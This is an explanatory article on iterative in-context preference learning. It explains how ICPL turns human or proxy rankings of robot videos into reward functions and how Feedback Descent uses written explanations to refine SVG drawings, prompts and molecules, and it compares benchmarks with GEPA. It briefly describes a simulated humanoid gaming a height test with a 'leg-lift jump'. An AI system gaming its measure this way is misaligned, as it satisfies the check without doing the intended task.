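# Iterative in-context preference learning: how language models refine outputs and reward functions from rankings

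## What does learning from preferences in context mean?

Iterative in-context preference learning is a way to improve a language model's outputs without retraining it, by repeatedly showing it which of its earlier attempts a judge preferred. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. In each round, the model produces some candidates, the judge compares them, and the model receives the result as part of its input for the next round. The candidates can be computer code, drawings, molecules written as strings of characters, or instructions for another model. The judge can be a person, a second language model or a scoring program.

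The two main methods are In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL) and Feedback Descent. ICPL (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) produces the code that scores a simulated robot's behaviour. Feedback Descent (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) attaches a written explanation to every comparison. Both are based on the observation that some qualities are easier to judge than to specify or produce.

A good jump is easier to recognize than to define. Height off the ground is easy to measure, but a simulated humanoid can gain height in odd ways. *ICPL* (2024), an earlier version of the ICPL paper, describes the most common one, a "leg-lift jump", in which the humanoid raises one leg, pushes off with the other, and then lowers the raised leg to stay in the air a little longer. This passes a height test but looks little like a person jumping. A volunteer can see the difference in a few seconds of video, but writing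 a formula for it would mean choosing joint angles, timing and posture, and then deciding how much each should count. The same is true of drawing. Lee and colleagues give the example of a unicorn in SVG, a format that describes a picture as code. Current models can reliably compare two rendered unicorns even where good unicorn code is hard to write.

Judging outputs is sometimes hard, though. Yu and colleagues left one task out of their trials with people because viewers could not tell from the video whether a robot dog was following random commands about speed and direction.

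### Two kinds of learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in an environment, receives a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The reward function is the code that computes the number. For a humanoid that should run as fast as possible, a typical ICPL reward function adds terms for forward speed and staying upright, and subtracts penalties for high force, unnatural joint angles and large movements. Training produces a policy, the rule that determines how hard to drive each joint given the body's current position and motion. Changing the weight on one term of the reward function may produce a different gait.

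*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used the term "in-context learning" for a model's ability to pick up a task from instructions or examples in its input, called its context. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that pairs "the sea" with *la mer* and "the window" with *la fenêtre*, then ends after "cheese". The model ideally continues with *fromage*. This involves no training, so the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, don't change, and the model retains nothing from the examples once they are no longer in its context.

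Learning from preferences is harder than learning the French vocabulary. The word pairs are correct answers that the model can imitate, but a preferred candidate is only better than its rival, and both may be poor. Yu and colleagues accordingly describe the task as reasoning about how different reward functions relate to the judgments of them, which takes more than copying an example.

### The standard route: fitting a reward model

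People were training agents on comparisons well before language models could write usable reward functions. The standard approach is preference-based reinforcement learning, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended to complex simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their system ran three processes at the same time. An agent acted in its environment and trained on predicted rewards. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward model was refitted to predict all the choices made so far, and its output became the agent's reward. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 of their own comparisons, which took less than an hour.

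A reward model produces scores, while the person supplies only choices, so the method needs a bridge from one to the other. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of candidates A and B (for video clips, the predicted reward summed over the clip), and exp is the exponential function. Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0. Then exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability that the judge prefers A is 2.72 / 3.72, or 0.73. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

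Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge preferred A and 1.31 if the judge preferred B, so the choices the model thought less likely change the weights more. To allow for mistakes by judges, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability never rises above 0.95, however wide the gap.

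Developers of language models use the same method, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe in its current form in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. For example, a labeller compares two replies to a student who must write to a professor about a late assignment. One is a courteous apology with a new date, and the other advises the student to "just say you were busy". The labeller marks the first as better, and the reward model learns to score it higher. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's weights so that it produces more replies of that sort. Zeng and colleagues caution that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons equally well unless the score of a reference answer is fixed. For instance, adding 10 to every score does not change the predicted preferences.

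The main drawback is the number of comparisons needed. The reward model usually starts with no information about what a jump is or why a person might care about legs. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning even a reward for pressing a button took more than 10,000 labelled comparisons. A language model has already learned a good deal about jumping, legs and buttons from its training text, and in-context preference learning is an attempt to use that knowledge.

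### The in-context route as a loop

Stripped of what is particular to any one method, the loop has four steps:

1. The language model generates one or more candidates from a description of the task.
2. The judge compares them with each other, or with the best candidate so far.
3. A program writes the candidates and the verdict into the context.
4. The model generates new candidates from the enlarged context, and the judge compares again.

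In symbols, if T is the task description, H the record of earlier rounds, M the language model, x the candidates and v the verdict, then round *t* consists of

x<sub>t</sub> = M(T, H<sub>t−1</sub>) and H<sub>t</sub> = H<sub>t−1</sub> + (x<sub>t</sub>, v<sub>t</sub>).

M carries no subscript, since it is the same model in every round. Only H grows. (A program may shorten the record to make it fit, or add other material such as training logs.)

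| | Standard route | In-context route |
|---|---|---|
| Where the comparisons end up | In the weights of a reward model | In text that the language model receives |
| What changes between rounds | The reward model and the policy | The record, the candidates and the current best |
| What stays fixed | The task and the rule for fitting scores to choices | The task and the language model's weights |
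| What remains at the end | A trained policy and a reward model | The best candidate and a readable record |

ICPL has reinforcement learning inside its loop. Its candidates are reward functions, which a person cannot judge by looking at the code, so the system first trains a policy on each one and films the result. This training changes the weights of the policies several times, but the weights of the language model that writes the reward functions stay fixed. ICPL uses the code that the language model writes in place of a reward model.

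Stanford AI Lab's blog post on Feedback Descent, *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, argues that new feedback stored as text takes effect at once, whereas updating the weights risks overwriting something the model already knew. The post also calls this "early territory" and says that nobody yet knows how much can be stored this way. The drawback is that deleting the text returns the model to where it began, although the best candidate survives.

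### Four kinds of feedback

The judge can give feedback in several forms. For example, a judge might watch three videos of a humanoid trying to jump. In video A it does the leg-lift jump and clears the ground, in video B it tries to jump with both legs but never leaves the ground, and in video C it falls over. The first two come from the trials in *ICPL*, where a volunteer in the first round chose a failed two-legged attempt over the leg-lift jump. Video C and the scores and wording below are made up for illustration.

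A preference is a judgment that B is better than A, with no reason given. A ranking puts several candidates in order, such as B, then A, then C. It can also be partial, with only the best and worst identified, here B and C. A numerical score rates each video separately, say 6 out of 10 for B, 5 for A and 1 for C. An explanation is text that comes with a preference, for example, "B is better because it pushes off with both legs. It should bend its knees further before take-off."

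Forms of feedback differ in how much information they can carry. This can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A preference between two candidates carries at most one bit, as Lee and colleagues stress. Naming the best and worst of six candidates picks out one of 30 possibilities, which is at most 4.9 bits, and a full ranking of six picks out one of 720, which is at most 9.5 bits. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits. An explanation has no fixed limit because the judge can make it as long as they like.

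But bits measure only how much information a judgment can carry, and some of what a judge provides may be noise. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a common assumption that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. Christiano and colleagues' judges did find it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Christiano and colleagues also fitted reward models to each type of feedback in simulation. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither type was reliably better on the Atari games. So the case for comparisons is fairly strong where scores have no natural scale, as when judging how human a jump looks, and weaker elsewhere.

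A model also can't learn from a score what to change, even if the scoring is consistent. The Stanford researchers imagine a judge who likes a cake's ganache and chocolate shavings, wants far more cherries, and writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake beat one that got a 3, but not that the judge wants more cherries. A preference for "B over A" has the same gap, because it could be based on the legs, the posture, the arms or the landing.

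### Selecting and informing

In such a loop, a preference can determine which candidate the model edits next, and it can also give the model evidence about what the judge wants.

Selection works even if the model is never told the verdict. Suppose the program gives it only the code behind video B and asks for variations. Some will be better and some worse, the judge picks again, and the jumps improve over several rounds. Informing, by contrast, requires the model to use the comparison. If its context contains both reward functions and a note that the judge preferred B, it can look for differences between them, guess that a two-legged push matters more than height, and write a new reward function based on that guess. It might even do this from scratch, without editing B.

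A preference without an explanation gives little information. If the judge might care about any one of eight equally likely features, one comparison can at best halve the list, so it takes three well-chosen comparisons to identify the feature. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so a comparison seldom divides the list that cleanly. An explanation can name the feature immediately. This is presumably why Lee and colleagues, in Feedback Descent, use preferences to choose the better candidate and explanations to guide the next edit.

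ICPL uses preferences in a single prompt both to select which reward function the model revises and to inform the revision. The prompt labels one reward function a good example and another a bad one, and tells the model, "You need to modify based on the good example." The good example is therefore the starting point and may also inform the changes, while the bad example can only inform them, since the prompt forbids the model to build on it.

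Two simpler procedures separate selecting outputs from giving the model information about what the judge prefers. In repeated sampling, the model produces many candidates without feedback and the judge keeps the best, so the verdicts are used only for selection. In direct prompting, the model answers once, given the task and perhaps the judge's criteria. If the criteria are included, the model can use them to shape its answer, but the judge doesn't choose among candidates.

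It is hard to tell from the outside whether the preferences in a working loop inform the model. In Yu and colleagues' running tasks, early reward functions mostly rewarded forward speed, and later ones added terms for staying upright and moving smoothly. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback was "not only selecting among samples, but also reshaping" the objective. They may be right, but selection alone could produce the same pattern. A model asked for a better reward function in every round will tend to add terms anyway, and a judge who keeps the best runner will keep the terms that help.

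*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a puzzle with made-up words, in which copying the nearest example led to one answer and applying the rules in the prompt led to another. Six models clearly favoured the copied answer, eight clearly favoured the rule-based answer, and three fell in between. In ordinary tests both methods often produce the same output, so a correct answer does not show which one the model used. The puzzle involved no judge and no preferences, so the numbers do not carry over to ICPL or Feedback Descent, but the same difficulty arises there. A model may improve from round to round either by making small changes to the winning candidate or by working out what the judge wants. Separating the two takes an experiment that allows one and prevents the other, for example by passing on the winning candidate while hiding that it won and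 what it beat.

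## How does ICPL turn rankings of videos into reward functions?

In ICPL, a language model writes reward functions, and a judge, without seeing any code, compares videos of the policies trained on them. Yu and colleagues at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and New York University first posted the paper in October 2024, and it appeared in the Reinforcement Learning Journal in 2026.

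ICPL takes much of its method from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which had OpenAI's GPT-4 write reward functions, trained a policy on each one, and gave GPT-4 the results so that it could write better ones. Eureka needs a formula that scores how well a policy does the task, and ICPL replaces that formula with a judge.

### The problem in symbols

Ma and colleagues start from a 2010 definition of reward design. A training algorithm A takes a reward function R and produces a policy π = A(R). A fitness function F scores every policy. The problem is to find the R that maximizes F(A(R)).

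For a robot arm that should open a cabinet, F is 1 if the door is open past a set point and 0 otherwise. F measures success well but is hard to train on, because an arm that never opens the door scores 0 every time and has nothing to learn from. A useful R also rewards partial progress, such as moving the hand towards the handle.

Nobody has a good F for jumping "like a real human". Yu and colleagues therefore replace F with a set of preferences D. Each preference has the form τ<sub>1</sub> ≻ τ<sub>2</sub>, where τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub> are trajectories (complete records of what an agent did) and the judge prefers the first. A policy satisfies the preference if it is more likely to produce τ<sub>1</sub> than τ<sub>2</sub>:

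P<sub>π</sub>(τ<sub>1</sub>) > P<sub>π</sub>(τ<sub>2</sub>), with P<sub>π</sub>(τ) = μ(s<sub>0</sub>) × ∏<sub>t</sub> π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) σ(s<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>).

Here μ(s<sub>0</sub>) is the probability of the starting state, π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) is the probability that the policy chooses action a<sub>t</sub> in state s<sub>t</sub>, and σ is the probability that the simulated physics then leads to the next state. The goal is to find an R for which A(R) complies with D as fully as possible.

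This is the aim, but ICPL never calculates any of these probabilities. The judge compares videos of different policies, each trained on its own reward function, and ICPL applies the judgment of each video to the reward function behind it. If video 4 looks best, reward function 4 becomes the good example. This assumes that each policy's performance reflects the quality of its reward function. Ma and colleagues point out that a reward function's success depends partly on the training algorithm and its settings, so a sensible reward function can still produce a poor video.

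### One experiment from start to finish

1. A program gives the language model a description of the task, such as "to make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and part of the environment's source code. The code shows which variables a reward function can use, for example the position of the torso, its velocity and the angles of the joints. It leaves out the reward function that came with the environment.
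2. The model writes six reward functions (K = 6). If any of them fails to run, the model writes replacements until all six do.
3. The program trains a policy on each reward function with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and makes a video of each trained agent.
4. The judge picks the best and the worst of the six videos.
5. The program puts the two matching reward functions into the prompt, one labelled good and the other bad, together with data from their training.
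6. The model writes six new reward functions, and the cycle repeats until there have been five rounds (N = 5). The judge then chooses the overall winner from the five round winners.

In most of the experiments, the judge is a program that supplies proxy preferences. It labels the reward function with the highest task score as good and the one with the lowest as bad. The language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, receives the labels but not the scores.

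Step 2 differs from Eureka, which generates 16 reward functions per round and relies on at least one of them running. ICPL replaces the functions that fail, so the judge always has six videos to compare. Training takes most of the time. A complete experiment with proxy preferences takes less than a day on a machine with one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, while an experiment with a volunteer takes two to three days.

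An experiment produces 30 reward functions, but the model gets back the code of only eight. After each of the first four rounds, it receives the top-ranked function as a good example and the bottom-ranked one as a bad example, but not the four in between. The ranking in round 5 only helps to choose the winner, since no sixth round follows.

ICPL also doesn't compare the winners of different rounds until the end. The winner of round 3, for example, has beaten five rivals from that round but hasn't been compared with the winner of round 2. The model edits it in round 4 even if the round 2 winner was better. The final comparison of all five winners can still select the better earlier candidate, but the rounds in between may have started from a weaker one.

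### What the model receives besides the verdict

The judge gives no reasons, but the prompt contains much more than the judge's two choices.

| In the context | Where it comes from | Which reward functions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" and "bad" labels | The judge | Best and worst of the latest round |
| Code | The language model | Best and worst of the latest round |
| Values of each component during training | The training program | Best and worst of the latest round |
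| Reward traces | The training program | Best of each earlier round |
| Descriptions of differences | A second language model | Each pair of consecutive round winners |
| Advice on reading the values and writing code | The researchers | The same in every round |

A component is one term of a reward function, such as the term for forward speed. The prompt requires every reward function to return its total and each component separately. The training program records each component at regular intervals, along with its highest, average and lowest values. A reward trace is the same kind of record for an earlier round's winner.

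In the published pseudocode, the prompt for a new round contains the traces of earlier winners, but descriptions of how the winners differ replace their full code. The second language model receives the task description and two consecutive winners, and is instructed only to describe how they differ. A description might record that the weight on speed went from 0.5 to 0.6. It doesn't explain the change, because the second model has no information about what the judge liked and does not infer it.

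Ma and colleagues introduced the component records, which they call "reward reflection", because a single score does not show why a reward function works. When they removed the records from Eureka's prompt and left only the task score, the average score relative to human-written reward functions fell by 28.6 per cent across the nine tasks of Isaac Gym, a robot simulator that ICPL also uses. This figure is for Eureka with an early GPT-4, so it does not carry over to ICPL. But a ranking gives even less information than a score about which term to change, so diagnostic data is at least as necessary for ICPL.

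On some tasks, the records may even come close to revealing the score. Suppose one component is exp(v − 5), where v is forward speed. If its recorded value climbs from 0.05 to 0.50 during training, the speed rose from about 2.0 to about 4.3, and the model could in principle work that out. When the task is to run as fast as possible, the judge is more or less scoring speed. Yu and colleagues correctly stress that the model never receives the task's own reward function or any value from it, but it can still receive values from a good proxy that it wrote itself. By contrast, no component measures how human a jump looks, so on that task the judge's choice adds information that the training data lack.

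ICPL works without explanations, but it uses component values as well as preference labels. Either or both could cause an improvement from one round to the next.

### What the feedback prompt asks for

The prompt starts with the history of earlier rounds, then gives the two reward functions from the latest round, each followed by its component values. It then gives the two labels and the instruction to edit only the good example, and introduces both as "the most important information."

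The rest of the prompt is fixed advice on interpreting the component values. If a component hardly changes during training, reinforcement learning is failing to optimise it, and the model should rescale, rewrite or discard it. If one component is much larger than the others, the model should rescale it to a proper range. The model must go through the components one by one before it writes any code.

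This advice comes almost word for word from Eureka. Yu and colleagues cut the tip about rewriting the whole reward function if the success rate stayed near zero, because ICPL has no success rate to report. They added the labels, the history and the instruction about which example to edit.

The prompt only requires the model to analyze whether the reward components train properly, which it could do for a single reward function without a judge. The model may also work out why the judge preferred one video to the other, since it has the code and values for both, but the prompt does not require this.

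Other tips concern the code itself. The model may apply the exponential function to a component to keep it within a fixed range, but it must then include a "temperature", a number that controls how quickly the transformed value changes. For instance, exp(−x/T), where T is the temperature, falls from 1 towards 0 as x grows. At x = 5, it equals 0.37 if T is 5 and 0.007 if T is 1.

### Five rounds with a running humanoid

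Yu and colleagues illustrate the process with one trial on the Humanoid task, using proxy preferences. The score measures how much distance the humanoid gains at each time step. The first winning reward function had three terms:

- speed: exp(v − 5)
- closeness to a target speed of 5: exp(−0.5 × |v − 5|)
- gentle movement: exp(−0.1 × the sum of the squared joint commands)

The table gives the weights in each round's best reward function and the score of the policy trained on it.

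| Round | Speed | Closeness to target | Gentle movement | Upright posture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 5.803 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – | 6.113 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | – | 7.915 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 8.125 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.232 |

The changes are small. Round 2 changed only the weights. Round 3 moved them further in the same direction and raised the constant in the gentle-movement term from 0.1 to 0.15. Round 4 returned that constant to 0.1 and lowered the one in the closeness term from 0.5 to 0.35, which made the penalty for missing the target milder. Only round 5 added a new term, which is largest when the body is vertical.

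The weights matter most while the humanoid is slow. Suppose it runs at a speed of 3 and its squared joint commands add up to 10. The round 1 reward function gives 0.25 for this but 0.27 for standing still with no effort, so an agent early in training has a slight incentive not to move. (This is simplified, since a humanoid that applied no force would fall over.) The round 4 reward function gives 0.19 for the same running and only 0.12 for standing still. At a speed of 7 the weights hardly matter, because the speed term is 7.4 and no other term can exceed 1. The new weights may therefore have helped mainly by getting the humanoid moving, although Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

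About three quarters of the total gain came in round 3. The other three steps added 0.31, 0.21 and 0.11, which are small compared with the standard deviation of 0.93 in final scores across five separate Humanoid experiments. The example shows an improving run, but it can't establish that each edit made the reward function better.

The target speed stayed at 5 in all five reward functions. Although the task was to run as fast as possible, the second term of each function gives slightly less reward once the humanoid goes faster than 5. If the model had inferred that the judge cared only about speed, it would have had good reason to delete this term, which the prompt allowed. Instead, it reduced the term's weight from 0.25 to 0.10. This looks more like tuning a winning candidate than inferring what the judge wants, as one would expect given the prompt's instruction to edit the good example.

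### Errors that a video doesn't show

A judge who sees only videos of the behaviour cannot correct the reward code. In another Humanoid trial, with a volunteer as judge, the chosen reward function subtracted three small penalties. The model wrote each one as exp(−x/T), where x is the amount of force, joint bending or movement. But exp(−x/T) gets smaller as x gets larger, so subtracting it slightly rewards the force, bending or movement it was meant to penalise. This sign error was in the first round's winner and was still there in the fifth round's.

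It did little harm, because the penalties were already close to zero. In round 2 the model lowered the temperatures from 1 to 0.1, commenting in the code that this would make the terms more significant. It did the opposite, reducing the penalty for x = 5 from 0.007 to practically zero. In round 3 the model raised the temperatures a little, with the comment "increased to try to make it effective". It raised them again in rounds 4 and 5, but only to 0.3 at most, which is still far too low. These edits follow the prompt's advice about components that hardly change, so they were probably a response to the training data and not to the volunteer's choices. The volunteer could not have pointed out the problem, because terms this small have no visible effect in a video.

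Ma and colleagues tried a form of feedback that can address such errors. The project page for *Eureka* shows a person steering a humanoid towards upright running with written comments instead of the automatic training data. The person first wrote that the humanoid moved in a forward squat jump, and next that it walked like a duck, with its legs alternating but its torso very low. After that it hopped on one foot. In the last comment, the person noted that the model had removed from the code the penalty for a low torso that it had added earlier, and asked for it back.

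Ma and colleagues showed 20 people who were new to the project two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best automatic reward function. A large majority preferred the one trained with written comments, even though it ran a little slower. The test covered only one humanoid and one series of comments, and no one compared it with a humanoid guided by rankings. But the request to restore the torso penalty specified the exact line to change, while an ICPL judge would have had to wait for a video of a humanoid that happened to be trained with the penalty again.

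## How does Feedback Descent use comparisons and explanations?

Lee and colleagues at Stanford University posted the Feedback Descent paper in November 2025 and revised it that December. The method keeps one best candidate and repeatedly tries to replace it. In each round, a language model writes a challenger, and the judge picks the better of the two and explains the choice in writing. The explanation goes into the model's context before the next attempt, as the written comments on the Eureka humanoid did.

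### The loop in symbols

Let x* be the current best candidate and x a challenger. The judge E compares the two and returns a pair:

E(x, x*) → (p, r)

Here p is the preference, which is 1 if the challenger wins and 0 if it loses, and r is the explanation. With M for the language model and R for the history, round *t* has four steps:

1. Propose: x<sub>t</sub> = M(x*, R).
2. Compare: (p<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>) = E(x<sub>t</sub>, x*).
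3. Record: add the pair (x<sub>t</sub>, r<sub>t</sub>) to R.
4. Update: if p<sub>t</sub> = 1, x<sub>t</sub> becomes the new x*. If p<sub>t</sub> = 0, x* stays as it is.

The first x* comes from the task description alone, for example "Generate SVG code for a unicorn". The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, or after a set number of consecutive rounds without a win.

The procedure uses the preference only to decide whether step 4 replaces the best candidate. Step 3 doesn't store the preference, although the model can usually tell from the explanation which candidate won. The model therefore gets nearly all its information about what the judge wants from the explanation.

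The name Feedback Descent refers to gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error, and a comment such as "needs more defined horn shape" gives a direction for the next edit. Lee and colleagues offer this comparison only as an intuition, since comments can be approximate and sometimes contradict one another.

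### A unicorn in two rounds

In the drawing experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes the SVG code, and a separate instance of the same model judges the rendered pictures using a written rubric. Under the rubric for anatomical realism, the neck should be about one and a half times as long as the head, the four legs should be distinct, and oversized eyes count against a drawing. The program shows the judge each pair in both orders and accepts a winner only if the two verdicts agree. If they don't, it tries again up to three times and then discards the comparison.

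The two rounds below are made up, but the judge's comments are based on examples in the paper.

The model first draws unicorn A from the task description. The history is empty in round 1, so the model has only A's code to improve on when it writes unicorn B. The judge prefers B because A's horn is out of line and its colours look flat, while B has better proportions. So p = 1, and B is accepted as the current best. B and the judge's comment go into the history.

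In round 2, the model receives B's code and the comment, and writes unicorn C. C has a nicely shaded mane, but its legs are detached from the body. The judge prefers B and writes, "make sure the legs are connected to the body". So p = 0, and B remains the best. C and the new comment still go into the history.

In round 3 the model works from B again, but with both comments in its context. It can try the shaded mane again and attach the legs, which it would not have learned to do from a preference alone. Losing candidates are therefore still useful, and they become more common as the current best improves.

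The paper gives conflicting accounts of how long a comment stays in the history. The main text describes a history that grows in every round, whichever candidate wins. The pseudocode in the November version also adds every comment, but empties the history whenever a challenger wins. In the example, this would delete the remark about A's horn when B replaced A. That may be sensible, because a complaint about A need not apply to B, but the model would then see only comments from comparisons the challenger lost. For the drawings, the appendix instead describes a prompt that accumulates "winning rationales". Anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose between these versions.

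### More than one best candidate

For molecules, Lee and colleagues changed the basic loop further. The system generates molecules in batches of eight, and the prompt contains the ten best examples so far, ranked from highest to lowest score. This fits the Stanford AI Lab blog post, which describes "a small frontier of top-performing candidates", whereas the algorithm in the paper has a single x*.

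A frontier lets the model combine the strengths of several candidates. In the post's example, one molecule is more drug-like. The other, a common heart medicine, binds better to the target protein because it contains a basic amine (a nitrogen group that can pick up a positive charge). A chemist could keep the core of the first and add an amine. If only the single best candidate is kept, the loser's code remains in the history, but the model starts every edit from the winner.

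The feedback on molecules also includes more than a preference and a comment. Each example comes with its numerical score and a long list of properties calculated by chemistry software, such as the number of rings and how readily the molecule dissolves in fat. The prompt also includes data on the target protein. The model has to work out from the list of properties why one molecule is better than another, for example because of its amine, since the feedback doesn't include an explanation. It is also prompted to state a chemical hypothesis before it proposes a new molecule.

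### Where the design differs from ICPL

| | ICPL | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A volunteer who watches videos, or a program that uses the task score | A language model for drawings, and scoring programs for prompts and molecules |
| Candidates per round | Six | One in the algorithm, two for prompts, batches of eight for molecules |
| Comparison | Among the six candidates of one round | Challenger against the best so far |
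| Result | The best and the worst | A preference and an explanation |
| Reasons given | No | Yes, though often from software |
| History | Training records of earlier winners and descriptions of how they differ | Earlier candidates with their explanations |
| Losing candidates | The worst one stays for one round, and the middle four drop out | They stay in the history with their explanations |

In the basic version of Feedback Descent, a new candidate replaces the current best only if the judge prefers it. ICPL has no such safeguard against getting worse between rounds, but it tries six candidates before choosing one. The time each round takes probably explains part of this difference. A drawing renders in moments, whereas ICPL's volunteers waited several hours between rounds while the policies trained. With only five rounds, it makes sense to try several ideas in each.

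ICPL could easily include written reasons for preferences. In *ICPL*, Yu and colleagues suggest that participants could explain their choices, which might guide the model more efficiently, but they leave this for future work.

The two methods are also more alike on this point than they appear in the table. ICPL gives its model the values of each reward component during training, and Feedback Descent gives its model the calculated properties of each molecule. A program produces both kinds of measurement, and the model must work out how they relate to the verdict. The judge that makes the choice also writes down its reasons only in the drawing experiments. For prompts, Feedback Descent uses a third approach, in which a language model proposes possible reasons and a statistical test filters them.

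### Turning test results into explanations

A prompt optimiser rewrites a language model's instructions so that the model does better at a task. Lee and colleagues used the tasks, models and programs from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). Most of the programs call the model several times, and each call, or stage, has its own prompt. For a question that needs several sources, some stages write search queries, others summarise the documents, and the last one answers the question.

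| Task | What the program must do | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles | 300 |
| IFBench | Obey exact rules about the answer, such as mentioning a word at least three times | 294 |
| HoVer | Find all the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim | 300 |
| PUPA | Get help from an untrusted model without leaking a user's personal details to it | 221 |

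The two models were Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

The preference is simple to obtain here, because the tasks come with scoring rules and the program can check which prompt does better. The explanation is harder. A score shows that prompt B beat prompt A but not what kinds of question made the difference. Lee and colleagues generate the explanation in five steps:

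1. The program runs both prompts on the training examples and sorts the examples into four groups: only A succeeds, only B succeeds, both succeed, or both fail.
2. The language model proposes hypotheses about the inputs and the outputs that might account for the groups, around 20 for each category.
3. The same model goes through the examples and marks which hypotheses apply to each.
4. The program tests whether each hypothesis is linked to one of the groups and discards those with weak evidence.
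5. The model receives both prompts and the surviving hypotheses, and writes an improved set of prompts.

The measure in step 4 is lift, which is an outcome's rate when the hypothesis applies divided by its rate across all examples. Suppose there are 150 training examples, and B alone succeeds on 15 of them, or 10 per cent. One hypothesis is that B does better on questions that compare two people. This applies to 30 examples, and B alone succeeds on nine of those, or 30 per cent. The lift is 30 / 10 = 3.

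A hypothesis about why one prompt wins needs a lift of at least 2, and a hypothesis about why both fail needs at least 1.5. Both kinds also need at least three supporting examples and must pass Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a link at least this strong would arise by chance. Lee and colleagues set the limit for this probability at 0.1. The made-up hypothesis passes easily, at about 0.0004.

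But 0.1 is a loose limit for so many hypotheses. Out of every 20 that have no real basis, about two could pass the test by luck, although the other two filters will catch some of them. False hypotheses do limited harm, because a prompt based on one still has to win its comparison. They could waste rounds, though, and a prompt that wins on a small training set may do worse on new questions. To address this, the instructions to the model warn that the patterns come from a small sample and must work on "thousands of unseen cases". They also tell it to avoid long checklists and to leave a simple prompt mostly alone if it already works.

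With Qwen3-8B, the loop ran for 10 rounds and tested two candidate prompts per round on 20 hard examples. With GPT-4.1 mini, it ran for up to 15 rounds, stopping early after five rounds without improvement. The published template has room for two sets of prompts and one comparison, with no separate place for older comparisons. In this respect, the experiment looks more like ICPL, which uses a good and a bad example from the latest round, than like the algorithm, which keeps a growing history.

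### Does Feedback Descent outperform GEPA?

Lee and colleagues compared Feedback Descent with three rivals:

- GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, chooses one that does best on at least one example, and has a language model revise one stage of it in response to written feedback on three examples.
- MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples for every stage, and uses a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well.
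- GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that has the model answer each question several times, then changes its weights to favour the answers that score better than the rest of the group.

The table gives the average score over the four tasks. GRPO has no result for GPT-4.1 mini because it requires access to the model's weights. The figures for the competing methods and the starting prompts come from Agrawal and colleagues' experiments.

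| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| GRPO | 51.1 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 55.1 | 59.7 |
| GEPA | 61.3 | 67.0 |
| Feedback Descent | 62.4 | 66.6 |

Feedback Descent scored 1.1 points higher than GEPA on one model and 0.4 points lower on the other. It had the best scores on IFBench and HoVer, while GEPA led on HotpotQA and PUPA.

These gaps are very small. The four test sets contain 1,115 examples, so 1.1 points is about 12 examples and 0.4 points is four or five. If each example is scored as a pass or a fail, the random choice of test questions alone gives each average a standard error of about 1.3 points. Running the optimiser again could also produce a different prompt with a different score. Lee and colleagues give no error bars for this experiment.

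Lee and colleagues also describe the result in three ways. In the paper's abstract, they write that Feedback Descent "outperforms" GEPA. When they discuss the scores, they call it "competitive" and add that they do not claim to have built a state-of-the-art prompt optimiser. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they write that it "matches" GEPA. The scores support "matches" but not "outperforms".

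The comparison also leaves out GEPA's Merge option, which Agrawal and colleagues tested and which combines the best stages of two successful sets of prompts. Merge raises GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 mini to 68.7, about two points above Feedback Descent. On Qwen3-8B, it lowers GEPA's average to 57.6, mostly because the IFBench score drops by 10 points. So the choice of GEPA version matters more than the difference between GEPA and Feedback Descent.

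The lead over the other two methods is more convincing. Feedback Descent beats MIPROv2 by about seven points on both models, and GRPO by about 11 on Qwen3-8B. GRPO scored lower even though it had 24,000 rollouts per task, compared with between 2,426 and 7,051 for GEPA. A rollout is one run of the program on one example. Agrawal and colleagues mostly trained GRPO by adjusting only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, but when they trained all the weights on a version of HoVer, GEPA's lead over GRPO was similar.

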